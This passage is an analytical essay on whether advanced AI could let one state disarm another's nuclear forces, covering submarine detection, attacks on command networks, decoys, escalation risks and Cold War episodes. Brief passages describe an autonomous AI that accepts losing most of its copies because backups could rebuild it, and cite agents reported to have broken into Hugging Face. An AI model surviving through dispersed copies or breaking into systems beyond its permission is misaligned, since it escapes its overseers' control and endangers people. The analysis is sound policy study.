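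The author thinks the risk differs by country. China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could go on reinvesting in its forces. Each year that the United States remained unsure of success, China would have more time to make success less likely. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the author expects its economy and conventional forces to become obsolete even while it keeps its warheads. The smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways of delivering them. On this account, a nuclear arsenal only delays defeat for a state that can't develop AI in the meantime.

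The evidence for the last step is rather thin. The author points to the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, partly because of the economic strain of the arms race. But although economic decline greatly reduced Moscow's influence, Moscow kept a nuclear arsenal capable of a second strike, which still limits Washington's leverage over it.

### When the attacker is not a state

All of this assumes that the attacker fears retaliation. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI system acting on its own behalf might not, because copies of it can be spread widely and restored from backups. Such a system could accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, since the surviving 1% could rebuild.

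The author agreed, arguing that the technological lead an attacker needs depends on how much harm it is willing to accept. A democracy would want near-certainty before striking China. A dictatorship might settle for less, and an AI that valued only the distant future might settle for much less. The author added that a government whose economy no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to protect them and could become more willing to take nuclear risks.

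This is a different way for deterrence to fail. The victim's command system could work perfectly and its missiles could land, but the threat of retaliation would not have discouraged the attacker. However, an AI would still need power stations, chip factories and people or robots to run them, and retaliation could destroy those within hours. Rebuilding from 1% is only plausible once machines can run an industrial economy without human help, which is a much stronger assumption than Pimpale makes. Until then, an AI that wanted to survive would have reasons to fear nuclear war similar to a government's.

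### How fast the AI is improving

Pimpale started from the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He wrote that AI in 2026 could do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and expected it to manage tasks of several days by the early 2030s. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

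It would be wrong to read this as a 27-fold improvement. The newer figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is a much easier standard. In February 2026 METR's best-scoring model managed about an hour at 80% and 14.5 hours at 50%. The 14.5 was probably too high, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% results by up to 20%. So at the same success rate the improvement over nine months was from 12–14 hours to 27, or roughly double. (A doubling every 3.6 months would have given more, but METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is loose.)

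METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends in the length of tasks that models complete at 50% and 80% success rates. If the 80% time horizon has also doubled, it is now around two hours, and at the current rate it would reach three working days in about another year. By this measure, Pimpale's timetable looks several years too slow.

Data on agents' work inside AI companies give lower numbers than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it improves. He has a good case about what AI can do,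 but OpenAI's figures give less support to his claim about the pace of improvement. Its agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on two-to-four-hour ones (23%), so the length of task they can handle more than doubled in seven months.

AI's contribution to a disarming attack also depends on which skills are improving. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. A computer can check some of the work on guidance software, but much less of the work of deciding whether a new sensor will work against an opponent who is trying to defeat it.

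Pimpale's argument also requires the lead to grow, and he expects it to, because a state with better AI can use it to improve its AI. Some evidence for this comes from the same news report, which describes a METR finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A developer moving at twice the pace of an unassisted rival would gain a year on it every year, but no frontier developer is unassisted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

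### Factories, launches and the defender's AI

Faster research shortens only the research part of a project. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with six spent on design, analysis and paperwork and four on testing and construction. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years. If AI did it a hundred times faster, the programme would still take just under 4.1 years. Pimpale accepts the general point and expects physical experiments to limit how fast work can go. He also worries that factory know-how is hard to automate because it is largely unwritten.

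Pimpale doesn't spell out what this means for the race between attacker and defender. In the example, the side with AI ten times better than its rival's finishes about six months sooner. Once both sides have AI good enough to make design quick, better AI helps very little, and the side with more factories and launch sites has the advantage. This doesn't apply if AI can also run the factories, as Aschenbrenner expects, or if better AI produces designs that need less testing. Pimpale explicitly does not rely on progress in robotics.

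The argument then depends mostly on the size of the AI gap. Pimpale puts the US lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. Seven months is shorter than any of his construction times, including the one or two years for satellites. He expects the lead to widen as governments begin to guard AI secrets, which is possible, but until then the US would have little time to carry out the scheme against China. He also cites Stefanick (2025), who concluded that over the next twenty years new technology would help those hiding submarines more than those hunting them. Pimpale replies that AI might help only one side. This is a reasonable reply in the case of Russia, which he expects to depend on freely available models several years behind the best.

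A defender can respond most quickly without AI, by using the forces it already has to keep more submarines at sea and move mobile launchers out of their garrisons. Pimpale agrees that a high alert level makes a disarming attack much harder. The smallest nuclear powers have few submarines and launchers to disperse, and no AI industry that could help them catch up. The argument that AI could make a disarming attack possible is probably strongest for these states, although Pimpale largely leaves them out.

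## The view that retaliation would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that AI could make missile launchers easier to track and command networks easier to break into, but they still expect deterrence to survive. A disarming strike would have to work against nearly every weapon at about the same time and on the first attempt, and the victim would have spent years making that harder.

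They made the case in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that also circulated as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), and at greater length in their interview with 80,000 Hours. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, lean the same way with less confidence in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, adds the less obvious argument that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches.

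### Finding all ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of them. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The table gives the same calculation for other chances of finding each submarine.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Finds all ten | Misses one | Misses two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
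| 90% | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |

An attacker who wants a 99% chance of finding all ten submarines therefore needs about a 99.9% chance of finding each one. Raising the chance from 95% to 99.9% means missing one submarine in 1,000 instead of one in 20.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, though one on patrol may well carry fewer. If a submarine launched 100 and 90% of them worked, about 80 would reach their targets against defences that stopped one in ten, and nine would against defences that stopped nine in ten.

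All these probabilities are illustrative, and others could easily favour the attacker. Britain normally keeps only one submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 95% chance of finding it has a 95% chance of finding every British submarine on patrol. A surprise attack in peacetime, which is when Pimpale thinks a disarming strike is most feasible, would also leave the attacker fewer submarines to find at sea, because most of the victim's would be in port.

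The table also treats each search as independent of the others. That would be wrong if the attacker relied on one new sensor that either works against this type of submarine or doesn't. If the sensor has a 95% chance of working, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding all ten submarines. But the remaining 5% is much worse than with independent searches, because the attacker finds none and all ten can fire.

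An attacker might also accept an imperfect strike. With a 95% chance of success against each submarine, it would have about a 91% chance of missing no more than one. Winter-Levy described a long dispute among nuclear specialists over whether such a result is worth anything. Most academics think it isn't, because if the United States destroyed 90% of Russia's arsenal, the other 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long followed the rival view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is hugely different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy considers this a political question, since what a country finds unacceptable depends on its leaders and on what is at stake.

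The academics' view seems right for a government that would lose no cities if it didn't attack. It is less convincing for a government that believes a nuclear war is about to start anyway, because that government might see losing two cities as the better of two terrible outcomes.

Better sensors don't help an attacker against silos, whose locations are already known. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that only multiple hits from powerful warheads would reliably destroy a hardened silo. An attack on the whole US force would therefore have to be very large, and early-warning satellites are good at spotting large launches.

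### Whether submarines and launchers will stay hidden

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound carries far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping makes the background louder every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean this way would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Some sensors would have to be placed in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as playing submarine recordings through an underwater loudspeaker.

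From roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy stresses that this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. He also expects threatened states to respond because so much is at stake, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt even though it was a superpower with strong reasons to protect its submarines.

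Missile launchers on trucks are easier to see than submarines but also easier to protect. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* modelled how satellites and other remote sensors could track them together. He concluded that crews can easily keep the launchers survivable today by making simple changes to how they operate, and that technical countermeasures could keep them survivable into the near future. Lalwani mentioned protecting launchers with netting over roads, dummy launchers, and moving in short bursts at night or under cloud.

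Driving faster helps too. A launcher that escapes observation for half an hour at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 15 kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour it could be anywhere within 30, which is four times the area to search or bombard. (The gain is smaller where there are few roads.)

Dummy launchers help real ones survive because even a small error rate in telling them apart can leave some real ones untouched. Say a country has 100 real launchers and 400 dummies, and the attacker's software tells them apart correctly 95% of the time. An attacker who trusts the software destroys 95 real launchers, wastes weapons on 20 dummies, and leaves five real launchers able to fire. An attacker who doesn't trust it has to hit all 500 to be sure of destroying every real one.

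Forecasts vary a good deal. Gottemoeller (2021) warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* that even mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable to detection. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) suggest in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies could expose mobile forces but might also protect them through better deception, communications and warning.

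Winter-Levy relies on the most confident forecast, Stefanick's, that missile submarines will remain dependable for at least 20 years. That is reasonable if research continues at roughly its present speed. But if AI speeds up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, 20 years of progress in detection might arrive much sooner.

### Fog-of-war machines

In October 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and armies still hide things from each other. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) explains why Geist thinks more powerful computers won't change that.

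Part of the explanation is bad data. A report of troop movements may come from an enemy agent, or a sensor may be faulty. An analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore, and can't get that theory from the same unreliable data. In KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023), Geist said that buying a bigger computer can't make up for knowledge you don't have.

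The rest of the explanation comes from theoretical computer science. More sensors rule out more false pictures of the battlefield, but the computing power needed to combine their data can grow much faster than the data do. If two images show the same ten moving vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the vehicles in the first to those in the second, but a standard shortcut finds the best match without trying them all. With a third image there are about 13 trillion combinations, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best one.

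Lin admires the book but notes that this kind of result concerns the worst case. Real battlefield problems may often be easier, and an approximate answer may take far less computing. Both points matter less for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle. An approximate answer that misses one submarine in 20 puts the attacker in the 95% row of the table, and an opponent can deliberately try to create worst cases that would seldom arise naturally. Winter-Levy said he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist in calling some of these problems intractable even for extremely advanced AI.

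Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI can also create confusion directly. In one kind of machine-learning system, one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, and both improve. The technique, which became famous for photographs of imaginary people, could also produce fake sensor readings of missile launchers. They imagine "fog of war machines", which would plan combinations of decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment that neither human analysts nor AI could make sense of. The hider can train such a system on complete data about its own forces, while the finder has only the data it manages to collect. Lin adds that the hider can test its countermeasures against its own forces and so learn what works before any war.

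This seems to be the best argument on this side of the debate, because it doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. Better AI would improve the fake launchers as well as the search for real ones. How much each side would gain is uncertain, since a convincing fake must look right on radar, in photographs and in its radio signals all at once. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), RAND researchers recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

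Missile defence has a similar problem. Software that separates warheads from decoys has to learn from data about decoys, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide those data or stage misleading tests. He estimated that a US system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

But deception can also help the attacker. Deception that hides a submarine does not protect the people who decide whether to order it to fire. Geist told KBIA that some nuclear wars are winnable if the victim lets the attacker win, for instance if a president mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and waits too long.

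### Four ways to send the order

An attacker who cannot find the submarines could try to stop the order from reaching them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the number of separate systems makes this very difficult. Their essay mentions command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, aircraft that the curvature of the earth hides from distant radar, and hundreds or thousands of satellites. Only a few of those satellites watch for missile launches, so the total overstates the redundancy.

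If there are four channels and the attacker can cut each with probability 0.9, all four fail about 66% of the time, provided the failures are independent. About one time in three, at least one channel still works, and one may be enough. Adding similar channels is inefficient, since it would take 44 in total to bring the chance that all of them fail below 1%. Making each channel tougher works better. If the attacker's chance against each of the four falls to 0.5, all four fail only about 6% of the time.

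If all four channels share a flaw that the attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting, the chance of losing all four is 90%. Adding more channels with the same flaw makes no difference. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent backups at once. A minor example occurred in June 1980, when a faulty chip put false numbers on the screens of several command posts.

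Like the submarine figures, the channel figures are illustrative. They also assume that the channels are independent, and AI might break that assumption. Two links that look separate on a diagram may use the same software, encryption equipment or supplier. Finding such overlaps means reading huge amounts of code and documentation, which AI is good at. Defenders can also use AI to look for them, and they have easier access to the code.

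Winter-Levy answers that states deliberately use different frequencies and software, and that some of their equipment may not be digital at all. But he and Lalwani concede that the risk could grow as states replace analogue and wired equipment with digital systems. Keeping even one channel that works differently helps a lot. If three channels share a flaw that the attacker can exploit 90% of the time, and the fourth is a plain radio link that the attacker can cut half the time, the chance of losing all four is 45%, compared with 90% if the fourth shared the flaw.

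### Simple weapons that still need an order

Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are primitive. The first ones had no computing equipment, and missiles can work with technology familiar to 1950s engineers. The weapons are not networked, so an attacker can't hack them directly, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that even very advanced AI could easily hear a submarine's engines through churning seawater.

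They acknowledge, though, that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders, which severely limits the argument from simplicity. A bomb with no computer in it is safe from hackers, but its crew still waits for an order that travels through computers. The president's sole authority to order a launch is also a single point of failure for all the channels, because four working links are useless if nobody can legally give the order.

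Goldstein and Salib expect a frightened state to harden its arsenal. It could delegate launch authority in advance, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. Governments already plan for the loss of their leaders, as with Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter system. Most drastically, the state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and trigger nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. This threat would not help against an attack on the command system unless the stockpile could explode without an order.

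They consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous because the measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. The measures still support the view that retaliation would survive, because a state desperate enough to accept that danger would be very hard to stop from retaliating.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

Soldiers normally practise difficult operations, but Winter-Levy argues that a state could not properly practise an attack on NC3, because testing malware on the real networks might look like the start of a first strike. The state would have to use a replica, which could only be as accurate as its knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world.

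An attacker who stays out of those networks knows too little. The obvious way to learn more is to get inside and stay there, but the risk of discovery grows with time, and discovery could take away the advantage of surprise. If the defender has a 5% chance each month of noticing an intruder, the intruder has a 54% chance of remaining hidden for a year and a 29% chance for two.

Some parts of a disarming strike are easier to test than others. A navy could practise finding its own submarines, and could check some of its guesses about foreign ones against their arrivals in port. But the standard in the table is very high. To show with 95% statistical confidence that a method works 99.9% of the time, the navy would need about 3,000 successes in a row. It still couldn't test the method against decoys that the opponent was saving for a war.

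Past cyber operations fit this pessimism about attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations because three characteristics have mostly confined them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change those characteristics, though not equally, so past operations may be a poor guide to future ones. For instance, AI might let an attacker build a much better replica of the target from fragments of information, but the attacker would still not know how much was missing from it.

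### What a president would have to believe

Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. She doubts the president would believe this, or would risk a nuclear war on it even if convinced.

Her doubt is reasonable even if the system is excellent. Suppose it reports a 99% chance of finding everything, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that China has fooled it in a way nobody has thought of, so that the attack would fail. The chance of success is then 0.9 times 0.99, or about 89%. If engineers improve the system until it reports 99.99%, the chance of success rises only to about 90%, because a higher reported figure does nothing to remove the president's doubt about deception. It doesn't help that even the engineers who build these systems struggle to trace how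 they reach a conclusion, as Lonergan (2025) notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

Leaders have also held back for other reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union did but never used that advantage to disarm it. Winter-Levy attributes this restraint to fear of starting another war, limits on what the public would tolerate, and reluctance to be the aggressor. A less scrupulous leader might not feel these constraints.

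Distrust of AI may also fade. Horowitz (2026) writes about "trust gaps", which arise when a technology improves faster than people's confidence in it. A president who has seen AI be right about many other things may come to believe it on this question too.

This is a weak point in the position, because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. If a president wrongly trusts a machine that has missed two submarines and orders a first strike, the victim can still retaliate, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani predict, but a nuclear war has already begun.

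### If AI moves too fast to answer

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their argument assumes threatened states have time to respond. Winter-Levy said dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI produces a military advantage faster than other states can adapt, either because AI improves very suddenly or because governments are slow. Lalwani agreed that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from subhuman to superhuman within weeks or months, could change the calculation about deterrence. In their essay, they write that such systems could threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict, especially if AI research becomes fully automated.

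They think some obstacles would remain even then. Armed forces would still have to test the new systems, rewrite their plans and get a political leader to agree, all of which would take longer than improving software. The laws of physics would also still limit what AI could do.

The hardest case for this view is an advance that nobody outside the attacking state could see. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors or large numbers of new ocean sensors. They might not notice if a state suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collects, since no new equipment would appear. Winter-Levy raised this possibility himself. Cheap countermeasures such as netting and dummy launchers can be deployed quickly enough to keep up with a sudden advance, but a government would have to deploy them before it knew whether it needed them.

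## The view that fear of such an attack is the main danger

A government that wrongly believes it is about to lose control of its nuclear weapons might use some of them first. An attack on NC3 could therefore cause a war even if it had no chance of working, and so could an attack that the government only imagined. Acton develops this view in detail in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that the United States could not take away Russia's or China's second-strike capability, now or in the foreseeable future. He finds this less reassuring than they do, because leaders in Moscow and Beijing may not believe it.

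Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) uses "inadvertent escalation" to mean escalation that results from operations or threats that nobody meant to be escalatory. The idea is older than cyber weapons, and the Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the main works on it.

An obvious objection to this view is that firing first at a country that can fire back is suicidal, even for a frightened state. Acton accepts that an all-out attempt to disarm the opponent is the less likely reaction. He thinks a frightened state would more probably use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to terrify the opponent into backing down. Or it might take a milder step that makes nuclear use more likely later, such as issuing threats or dispersing its mobile launchers. Dispersal is also the quickest protection against a disarming strike, so an opponent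 can't easily tell whether it is defensive or preparation for an attack.

### An intruder in the network

In most cyberattacks, the attacker has to get into a network and learn how it works before doing any damage. A spy who only wants to read the traffic has to get in too, and Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that the network's operators often can't tell which kind of intruder they have found. Analysts worry most about a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis.

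Acton notes that working out what a piece of malware can do is slow and may take longer than the crisis lasts. Even if analysts establish that the malware can only copy data, an attacker could use the same vulnerability to bring in something destructive until the analysts find and fix it.

Even an intrusion meant only for spying would be alarming. A country can never be certain that the netting over its launchers works, but if it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that at least one of its defences has failed and may fear that the intruder has learned where the launchers are. Yet the intruder's motive may be defensive. Each side in a crisis wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and access to a network might show this continuously, which satellites in low orbit can't do.

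Finding no sign of an attack may not reassure a government either. Suppose a government at war thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. If its sensors would detect 99% of missile attacks and they show nothing, the chance of a missile attack falls below half a percent. If its network monitors would detect only 20% of cyberattacks and they show nothing, the chance of a cyberattack falls only to about 26%. Acton concludes that a state could rationally suspect an attack without any sign of one because it believes its opponent is very good at hiding. Ordinary faults then become suspicious, and when an old component fails, the staff responsible for it may be quick to blame sabotage.

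The victim can also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that he and his colleagues "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Today China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to probe US nuclear networks, so the United States might discover one country's malware during a crisis with another.

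Malware meant for an ordinary military network might spread to a nuclear one. AI agents could cause a similar accident even if nobody had chosen a military target. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules. A government that found such agents in a sensitive network would find it hard to believe that nobody had sent them.

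### Satellites with two jobs

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, radars or networks for both nuclear and conventional operations. US early-warning satellites, the standard example, watch for nuclear attacks and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. If those defences were working well in a war in Europe or Asia, Russia or China would have a good conventional military reason to attack the satellites, and some Chinese strategists advocate doing so.

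The United States has few of these satellites to attack. Acton (2018) counted six for detecting an attack and four for communicating with nuclear forces once the country had retired its older systems, with a handful of backups on the ground and in aircraft (*Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*). General William Shelton, who commanded the Air Force's space forces, said in 2014 that losing a single early-warning satellite could end continuous coverage of possible launches.

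To Washington, an attack on these satellites might look like the first step of a nuclear strike, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even if the United States were entirely confident in its submarines and had no fear of being disarmed, it could still conclude that Moscow was blinding its missile defences before launching. Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". The US policy of damage limitation depends on sensors and communications, and if those were about to fail, a president might feel that the last chance to destroy enemy weapons was about to pass. Acton thinks such an operation would almost certainly fail, but political leaders may not fully understand that.

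The same confusion can arise over weapons. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* gives the example of China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. US forces targeting conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and China would regard this as an attack on its deterrent.

Some experts think governments underrate the problem. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* that politicians and officers, including Russian ones, wrongly assume that any escalation would be deliberate. Command systems are also likely to be attacked early in a war. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains why limited or reversible attacks on them would tempt both sides in a crisis. The public and other countries would mostly not see the attacks, and the attacker would gain a military advantage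 and show that it was willing to run risks.

Entanglement might protect the satellites by making an attacker fear this misunderstanding, but only if the attacker knows that the satellites matter for nuclear war and expects the victim to misread the attack. Arbatov and his co-authors, however, describe a military culture that doesn't think much about misreading.

### Weapons that nobody can show

Governments can show off nuclear weapons without weakening them much, because knowing that a missile exists does little to help anyone stop it. Soviet leaders, for example, paraded missiles through Red Square. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this openness is at least as important to deterrence as the weapons' destructiveness, since it lets each side roughly estimate the losses a war would bring. Cyber weapons, by contrast, are hard to reveal without weakening them,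 because a threat detailed enough to convince the victim also shows the victim what to repair. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it was useless within weeks of its discovery.

A state that can disrupt an opponent's command system has to keep this secret, because revealing the ability would mean losing it. Suppose two countries dispute an island, and one has secretly gained access that it thinks gives it an 80% chance of blocking the other's launch order. The other still believes its deterrent is intact, so it stands firm and expects the intruder to back down, as it would have done without the access. But the intruder now thinks retaliation is unlikely and presses harder. If both knew about the access, they could probably settle.

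The intruder may also be wrong about the 80%, because it has never been able to test its access properly. If it expects the victim to find the vulnerability eventually, it has a reason to act while the access lasts. Gartzke and Lindsay show that "use it or lose it" pressure, which writers on this subject usually attribute to the victim, can affect the attacker too.

Acton thinks the danger is greatest when a state discovers an intruder, but Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about an intruder that is never found. They concede that a state might panic if it found one, but they think it might instead learn that it was weaker than it had supposed and agree to a compromise. Either danger is possible, and which is worse probably depends on whether the discovery would come during quiet negotiations or after the shooting has started.

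Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They add that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even in peacetime, governments that merely believe advanced AI will bring decisive superiority have a motive to attack before a rival gets it. On this reasoning, Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might do harm even if it is false. However, Rendall and colleagues also note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not fear it enough to start a war.

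### RYaN, Able Archer and Canopy Wing

The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the best-documented case of a nuclear power that feared decapitation. NATO planned to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe from November 1983, which could have reached Soviet command posts very quickly. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the Soviet response using East German intelligence files. In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. They announced an operation to detect the preparations, called RYaN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

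The KGB eventually created 300 posts to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack and compiled a catalogue of 292 warning signs, of which East German intelligence thought it could monitor 226. Some were sensible, such as the movements of the aircraft from which a US president would direct a nuclear war. Agents also had to report on blood bank stocks, the heads of churches and the White House car park. With so many signs, some are likely to be present even when no attack is being prepared. If each of the 226 had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 11 would appear each month.

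Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, became alarmed by the reports, and asked for more.

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe. The telegrams reported a non-existent alert at US bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive points out that the exercise matched several signs in the RYaN catalogue. The wider manoeuvres that autumn included flying 16,000 US troops to Europe under radio silence, and staff in the exercise wore protective suits and used a new message format for nuclear release.

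Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Some rank it second only to the Cuban missile crisis, while others think it was much less dramatic. US officials also disagreed. Intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not really feared imminent war, but a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

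The East German files don't settle it, because they contain no RYaN report from November 1983 and the catalogue of warning signs that Jones compares with the exercise was produced later, so the KGB could have revised the list by then. East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. The files do show that in August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the signs needed revising and that they had to avoid being deceived by them. Both men seem to have worried about false warnings, which suggests that the system had some sceptics. There is therefore strong evidence of a Soviet fear of decapitation, but only weak evidence that it nearly caused a launch in 1983.

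The Soviet fear was exaggerated, but Washington was working on something like what Moscow imagined. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, a secret US programme whose documents reached East German intelligence. The measures listed included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack to make a counterattack impossible, destroying command centres, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think the programme made sense only together with a strike on the weapons themselves, because a blinded opponent would eventually recover. They warn that the details are sketchy, and the surviving account comes through East German sources.

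The blog post *A Young, Lonesome, Gay US Airman* (adamfoxie 2013), which reprints a BBC report, names the spy as Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist. Kidwell's official Air Force history, *Jeffrey Martin Carney*, dates Carney's recruitment to 1982, when he was serving in Germany. If he was the source, RYaN had already begun before the leak, so the leak would have confirmed the suspicion rather than caused it, and a government that has seen one such plan has good reason to assume there are others.

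### Threatening nuclear use in reply

One way to protect a command system is to threaten anyone who interferes with it. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", such as non-nuclear attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. As far as Acton knew, the United States had never explicitly made such a threat before.

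He thinks it was a mistake. If these systems served only nuclear purposes, an attack on them would almost certainly be preparation for nuclear war, and a nuclear reply might make sense. But many of them also serve non-nuclear purposes. Attacking a satellite would probably kill nobody, whereas a nuclear reply could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions. Moscow and Beijing might therefore assume that the president was bluffing and attack anyway. The president would then have to choose between carrying out a disproportionate threat and weakening every other nuclear threat the United States makes.

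The threat is even less suited to covert intrusions. Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, accepts that it might deter severe and open attacks but argues that it can't deter ambiguous ones, because the United States may not detect them or know who is responsible. She recommends that the United States assume intruders will get in and build systems that keep working when they do. Acton proposes putting 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes. Each would be less capable than today's sensors, but an attacker would have to destroy many of them.

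The Biden administration's 2022 review did not repeat the explicit reference to command systems. It kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and stated that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks, which it did not list. Under that wording, a rival can't be sure whether an attack on command systems would bring a nuclear response.

### Remedies that raise the risk

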